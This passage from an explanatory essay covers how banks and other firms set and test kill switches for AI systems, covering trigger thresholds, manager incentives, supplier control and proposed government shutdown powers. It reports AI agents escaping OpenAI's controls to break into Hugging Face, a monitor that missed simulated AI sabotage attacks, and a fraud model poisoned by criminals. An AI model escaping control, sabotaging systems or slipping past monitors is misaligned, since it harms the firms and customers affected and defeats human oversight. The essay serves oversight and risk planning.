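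| Switch to the rules if the model flags | False alarms from a healthy model | Average time to catch the poisoned model |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 100 payments in an hour | About 1.3 a day | About 1¼ hours |
| Fewer than 80 payments in an hour | About 1 a year | About 10 hours |

(This assumes that payments arrive at a steady rate. A real bank would compare each hour with the same hour in earlier weeks, and would see more variation.)

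Suppose staff need an hour to recognise a false alarm and restore the model, and each blocked payment costs £5. Using the rules instead of a healthy model for that hour would cost about £1,700, so the sensitive trigger's false alarms would cost about £790,000 a year. The sensitive trigger would catch a poisoned model almost nine hours sooner, but that would save only about £7,200 each time. It would save money overall only if the model were poisoned more than 100 times a year.

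The sensitive trigger may still be worth having if it only alerts an investigator, who can check a quiet hour in a few minutes while the model keeps working. The bank could alert a person at 100 and stop the model automatically at 80.

A trading firm, by contrast, needs triggers that react within seconds, and it will have to accept more false alarms. If a fault costs £10,000 a minute, as in the earlier trading example, a ten-hour delay would cost £6 million.

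A trigger also detects only the faults that change what it measures. If criminals have taught a model to overlook only expensive phones bought at night, the number of purchases it flags may hardly change. In *The Kill Switch Is the Smoke Alarm, Not the Fire Code*, Meghji, the former chief innovation officer of the US Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, calls this kind of fault "the quiet disaster", in which a model's slightly wrong decisions continue for months because nobody measures them. He believes most institutions have no tripwires that define abnormal behaviour, though he gives no figures.

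There is some evidence that firms had suitable measurements before the recent spread of AI agents. The 2022 edition of the Bank of England's *Machine learning in UK financial services* asked firms for details of their most advanced application and of one in a critical business area. Only 45 firms answered the first question and 34 the second. In 63% of cases, firms compared the application's results with those of a model that did not use machine learning. Firms can use such a comparison to trigger a shutdown only if they have also decided how large a difference should lead to one.

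### Automatic and human stops

A firm can also require staff to pause an AI system when they can't tell whether an alarm is real. In July 2026, AI agents escaped OpenAI's controls and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI then overhauled its emergency procedures. An AI monitor now alerts staff when an agent appears to be doing something dangerous, and they must pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*.

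OpenAI's rule reverses the usual burden of proof by requiring someone to be convinced that a system has no fault before leaving it on. This helps when the evidence is unclear or the person on duty is reluctant to decide.

Half an hour would be a reasonable limit for the bank with the poisoned fraud model, which would lose about £400 more in that time than under the fixed rules. It would be far too long for a firm like Knight Capital, which lost an average of $10 million a minute. When losses are that fast, the system has to stop before people investigate. OpenAI aims to make shutdown fully automatic for severe problems.

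OpenAI says its current monitor would have alerted staff more than a day before the Hugging Face breach. That is encouraging, but a monitor that catches a known attack is easier to build than one that catches a new attack.

Anthropic, another AI developer, tested its automatic monitor on 40 simulated attacks, running it ten times on each. Axios reports that the monitor caught eight of the attacks every time and missed half of the 40 every time. If it had had a 50% chance of catching any attack on each run, only about one attack in 1,000 would have escaped all ten. The monitor therefore had blind spots that repeated checks could not fix. The attacks involved sabotage by AI rather than payment fraud, but a bank's monitor could have a similar blind spot for faults its designers did not anticipate.

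People may notice what a monitor misses, but they can't review everything an AI agent does. Meghji points out that an agent can take a thousand bad actions in 20 seconds. The Bank of England's *Summary of AI roundtables* (2026) reports that participants from regulated firms, meeting with the Bank in late 2025, said the use of agents called into question the idea of keeping a person involved in each decision. Several wanted more emphasis on testing, monitoring and limits on a system's outputs. The *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) report that members of the consortium, which advises the Bank, suggested preset automatic circuit breakers for some higher-risk uses.

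Meghji recommends that firms first slow a system down, then restrict what it may do, then require human approval, and only then stop it. A bank that suspects a problem with its payments agent could cut the agent's limit from £10,000 to £200 while someone investigates. This does little harm if the suspicion is wrong, so the person on duty can do it on weak evidence. But each step takes time, so a firm should immediately stop a trading program that is sending thousands of bad orders.

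### Reluctance to stop a profitable system

A manager with the authority to shut a system down may see the alarm yet leave the system on because it makes money. Buckley and colleagues compared this with the years before the 2008 financial crisis, when senior managers struggled to understand the risks of complicated debt products and had little reason to stop selling them, because the profits raised their pay and reputation.

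Their remedy is again personal responsibility, including the threat of losing the right to run a financial firm. They concede that this leaves the profit motive unchanged, so the remedy works only if the threat outweighs the reward for carrying on.

Without such a threat, the manager usually has more to lose personally by ordering a shutdown than by waiting. Everyone can see the income lost through a shutdown, and the manager will get the blame if the system turns out to be sound. The harm from a faulty system may take months to emerge, and the manager may have another job by then.

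Suppose that stopping a working system would cost the manager £20,000 in lost bonus, while leaving a faulty one on would cost them £5,000. A manager who considered only these sums would wait until they were 80% sure of a fault, since 20,000 / (20,000 + 5,000) = 0.8. In the earlier example with a four-hour investigation, the firm would want them to stop the system at 58%.

| Manager's loss for wrongly stopping | Manager's loss for wrongly waiting | Manager stops the system when at least |
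|---|---|---|
| £20,000 | £5,000 | 80% sure of a fault |
| £20,000 | £14,300 | 58% sure |
| £20,000 | £80,000 | 20% sure |
| £7,000 | £5,000 | 58% sure |

A moderate penalty for waiting would lead the manager to stop the system when the firm would want it stopped, but an £80,000 penalty would lead to many needless stops. The firm could get the same result as the moderate penalty by reducing the bonus at stake from £20,000 to £7,000, for instance by promising that nobody will lose much pay for stopping a system on reasonable evidence. Reducing the bonus at stake is probably better, because it doesn't frighten careful people away from the job. But the firm's 58% is based only on its own losses. If customers or other firms would suffer too, regulators may want managers to act on weaker evidence.

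Penalties also depend on proof, and Buckley and colleagues expect regulators to find it hard to show negligence when nobody can establish how an AI system works. A good record of decisions would help. Meghji recommends logging every time staff override, slow down or shut off a model, and why. To help show negligence, the log should also include the times when staff saw an alarm and left the model on.

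Buckley and colleagues propose adding independent review committees. They cite Axon, a police equipment maker whose managers accepted its ethics board's recommendation not to use face recognition in body cameras for the time being. Other committees have had less effect, and Google disbanded one after disagreements. A trading fault leaves only a few minutes to act, which is too short for a committee to meet, but the committee can choose the shutdown triggers beforehand, when nobody has to give up that day's profits.

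A manager can also be reluctant to order a shutdown because there is no fallback, in which case the kill switch "exists only on paper", as Duffus and May put it. Personal liability won't help much then, because the manager may be right that a sudden stop would do more harm than letting the system run.

### What the surveys can show

In April 2026, Wolters Kluwer asked 230 US banking professionals in which area of AI incident response their institution was least prepared (*AI Risk and Governance Index*, 2026). Respondents could choose one of four answers. About 38% chose reporting AI failures to regulators and 34% chose kill-switch protocols. The rest chose compensating customers or preparing for attacks.

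The headline of American Banker's *72% of banks lack AI model 'kill switches,' failure reporting* greatly overstates the survey's findings, though the article gives the question correctly. Wolters Kluwer (2026) also described the 34% in its press release as people who said that kill-switch protocols "aren't in place".

The two leading options together drew 72% of the answers, which suggests that these areas worry bankers more than the other two. Everyone had to pick one of the four areas as the weakest, so random answers would have given these two about 50%. The result doesn't show how many banks can stop a model, because a banker who chose the kill switch may still have one that works, and another may have no switch but have chosen reporting because it is even worse. The figure also counts people rather than banks.

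The respondents may also not have been the right people to ask. Most were senior, but the two largest groups were heads of credit risk or underwriting and heads of regulatory reporting or data engineering, each with less than 10% of the total. A head of underwriting may not know how quickly the operations team could disconnect a fraud model.

UK surveys have asked about safeguards more directly. The first edition of the Bank of England's *Machine learning in UK financial services* found that alert systems and human involvement were the most common in 2019. McKee, Whittaker and Carty (2019) reported that more than 60% of firms used them, while the use of backup systems and kill switches varied. In 2022, firms named clear lines of accountability as a key way to reduce risk. These answers describe formal arrangements, which may not work in practice. For instance, an alert is useful only if someone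 reads it, and Knight's staff generally didn't read the 97 emails about its router.

The latest survey, by the Bank of England and the FCA, drew 196 responses in 2026. Firms already using AI agents mostly used them to support human decisions, and only 2% of respondents reported agents with broad autonomy, according to Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026). In most firms, then, a person can still stop an agent's work by declining to act on its recommendations, unless they have got into the habit of accepting them all. About a third of the US bankers in the Wolters Kluwer survey called that habit the greatest human risk to AI safety, ahead of badly designed incentives.

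The UK results describe only the firms that took part. Most of the detail comes from 105 firms that completed the full survey (Legal 500, *AI In Financial Services*, 2026). Participation was voluntary (Berchem, *Keeping an eye on AI in financial services*, 2026), so firms with well-organised AI controls may have been more willing to answer. The 2024 edition, the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services*, reported results anonymously and combined them by sector, so outsiders can't compare a firm's answers with what happened in its next incident.

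None of these surveys timed a shutdown, and banks do not appear to have published results from timed drills with AI systems. Real incidents offer a few rough timings. Knight's router ran for about 45 minutes while staff tried to repair it. The Tokyo Stock Exchange's normal controls had failed, so it ordered staff to cut the network connection, 18 minutes after announcing that trading would not open. Both organisations were improvising, so a well-prepared bank should be faster, but outsiders cannot tell by how much.

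Sumeet Chabria, a consultant and former Bank of America technology executive, told American Banker that a kill switch "you haven't tested in production isn't a control". A bank could run such a test on 1% of its cards at a quiet hour, without warning the staff on duty. It would time four intervals:

- from the start of the simulated fault to the alarm
- from the alarm to the decision
- from the decision to the last payment that uses the model's score
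- from that payment to the first one that the fallback handles

If the decision takes 25 minutes and everything else takes three, faster software won't help much. The bank would do better to clarify the trigger or give the night shift more authority. It should also repeat the test when the named person is on holiday.

Even a good drill may make people look more decisive than they are. Stopping a model on 1% of cards costs almost nothing, and staff will soon suspect that the alarm is a test. They may hesitate much longer over a real shutdown that could cost the bank a day's profits.

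### When a supplier controls the system

Much of the authority to order a shutdown may lie outside the bank. Suppliers provided 39% of the AI systems in the 2026 UK survey and 53% of those that mattered most to the firms. Lewis Silkin reports that both shares had risen significantly since 2024.

A bank can usually stop using a supplier's fraud model by cutting the connection and ignoring its scores. This may not be enough if the supplier deals with customers directly. Suppose a debt collection agency uses AI to call a bank's borrowers, and the AI starts threatening people who have already paid. The agency may have the borrowers' details, so the calls could continue after the bank cuts the connection. The bank then needs a contract that lets it order the agency to stop. Duffus and May warn that older software contracts typically don't give banks this kind of authority. They also recommend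 that contracts require suppliers to report incidents promptly, pass on complaints that point to a fault and tell the bank when a model changes.

The supplier can also stop a system that the bank wants to keep running. If the supplier finds a dangerous fault in a model, it may withdraw the model from every customer at once. Under a rule like OpenAI's, it might do so within half an hour and without knowing which customers were using the model for something critical. Members of the Bank of England's advisory group reported that suppliers often make changes at short notice, and that firms have limited control over these changes.

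The market for AI models is already concentrated. In the 2026 survey, the three largest suppliers of models accessed online accounted for 54% of the supplier relationships that firms reported. For cloud and computing services, the top three accounted for 79%. Firms considered many of their cloud suppliers critical and hard to replace, but only a minority had tested their plans for leaving one.

For now, suddenly losing a general-purpose AI model would probably disrupt office work more than payments or trading. Even counting planned uses, fewer than 10% of survey respondents expected agents to execute trades, start payments or approve outcomes for customers. Many of the machine-learning applications firms described in 2022 used decision trees, which a bank can run on its own computers. But generative AI now makes up 56% of the AI systems that UK firms report, so more of their work is likely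 to depend on models that a supplier can withdraw.

A second model is a good fallback only if it stays available when the first is not. A model from the same supplier might have the same fault, and one from a different supplier might run in the same cloud or use the same data. Members of the advisory group warned that such shared dependencies can make systems fail together even when their models are different. Fixed rules running on the bank's own computers avoid most of these problems but are less accurate.

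Suppliers could also reduce the damage by shutting down only part of a service. Salesforce's MuleSoft sells Agent Kill Switch, which can halt a single request, a session, an agent or a company's whole account, according to Axios. If one bank's agent goes wrong, a supplier with such controls could stop it without affecting other customers. But if the fault is in a model that all the customers share, stopping one account won't remove it.

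### A shutdown ordered by government

A government might also want to stop an AI system that its owner would prefer to leave on. UK members of Parliament have proposed an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would let ministers create emergency shutdown powers, according to A-Team Insight's *Why an AI ‘Kill Switch’ Is Harder Than It Sounds*. In a security or operational emergency involving AI, the Secretary of State could, as a last resort, order the shutdown of a data centre, or of an AI system that a data centre uses or runs.

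When A-Team Insight described the amendment, the government had not endorsed it and the House had not yet considered it. Even if Parliament adopted it, ministers would have to make regulations before anyone could give such an order.

The argument for letting ministers order a shutdown is that the government would need a way to intervene if an AI system threatened public safety or national security. Managers who hesitate to stop a profitable system may hesitate even longer when most of the harm falls on other people, whereas a minister's pay doesn't depend on keeping it running. An order could also work well if the system runs at a single site in the UK, for example when someone is using it to attack critical services.

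The main objection to cutting the power to a data centre is that it serves many customers. It may house trading systems, settlement of completed trades, market data and banking apps, none of them connected with the dangerous AI. If the power went off without warning, trading firms could lose contact with their open orders, and bank payments could fail. The dangerous system might meanwhile keep running in another country.

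This objection is strong against closing a whole data centre but weaker against the amendment, which would also allow an order against a single AI system. The narrower order is harder to carry out because the operator has to know exactly where the system runs and what else depends on it. A-Team Insight notes that without that information, the authorities may have to choose between leaving a dangerous system on and disabling services far beyond the original incident.

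Ministers could make the same two kinds of error as a bank manager, but they would know less about what a shutdown would interrupt. They may understand the threat well without knowing that a trading firm is halfway through a sale. Regulations could require them to consult the Bank of England first where time allows, or to keep a list of the critical financial services at each large data centre. Even five minutes' notice would let many trading firms cancel orders and pass their positions to a trader elsewhere. But notice could also warn an attacker, and in some emergencies five minutes would be too long to wait.

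A more drastic proposal is to build the switch into the hardware. In 2024, the Center for a New American Security, a research institute, proposed AI chips that run only with a valid licence, Axios reports. A government could then stop a system by withdrawing or refusing to renew the licence, wherever the chips were. Such chips would fail closed, so if the licensing service broke down, a bank's fraud model could stop without anyone ordering it to. The institute accepts that today's versions of the technology would need to be made harder to get around, and that countries would have to coordinate.

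A bank probably couldn't challenge an emergency order in time to prevent an interruption, so it would have to prepare for one. If its fraud model and its backup rules run in the same data centre, one order could stop both. Keeping the rules at another site, on ordinary chips and with another supplier, would protect the bank against most of these orders. Monzo's backup, Stand-in, runs on a different company's cloud from the bank's main systems, though Monzo built it to survive technical failures rather than government orders.
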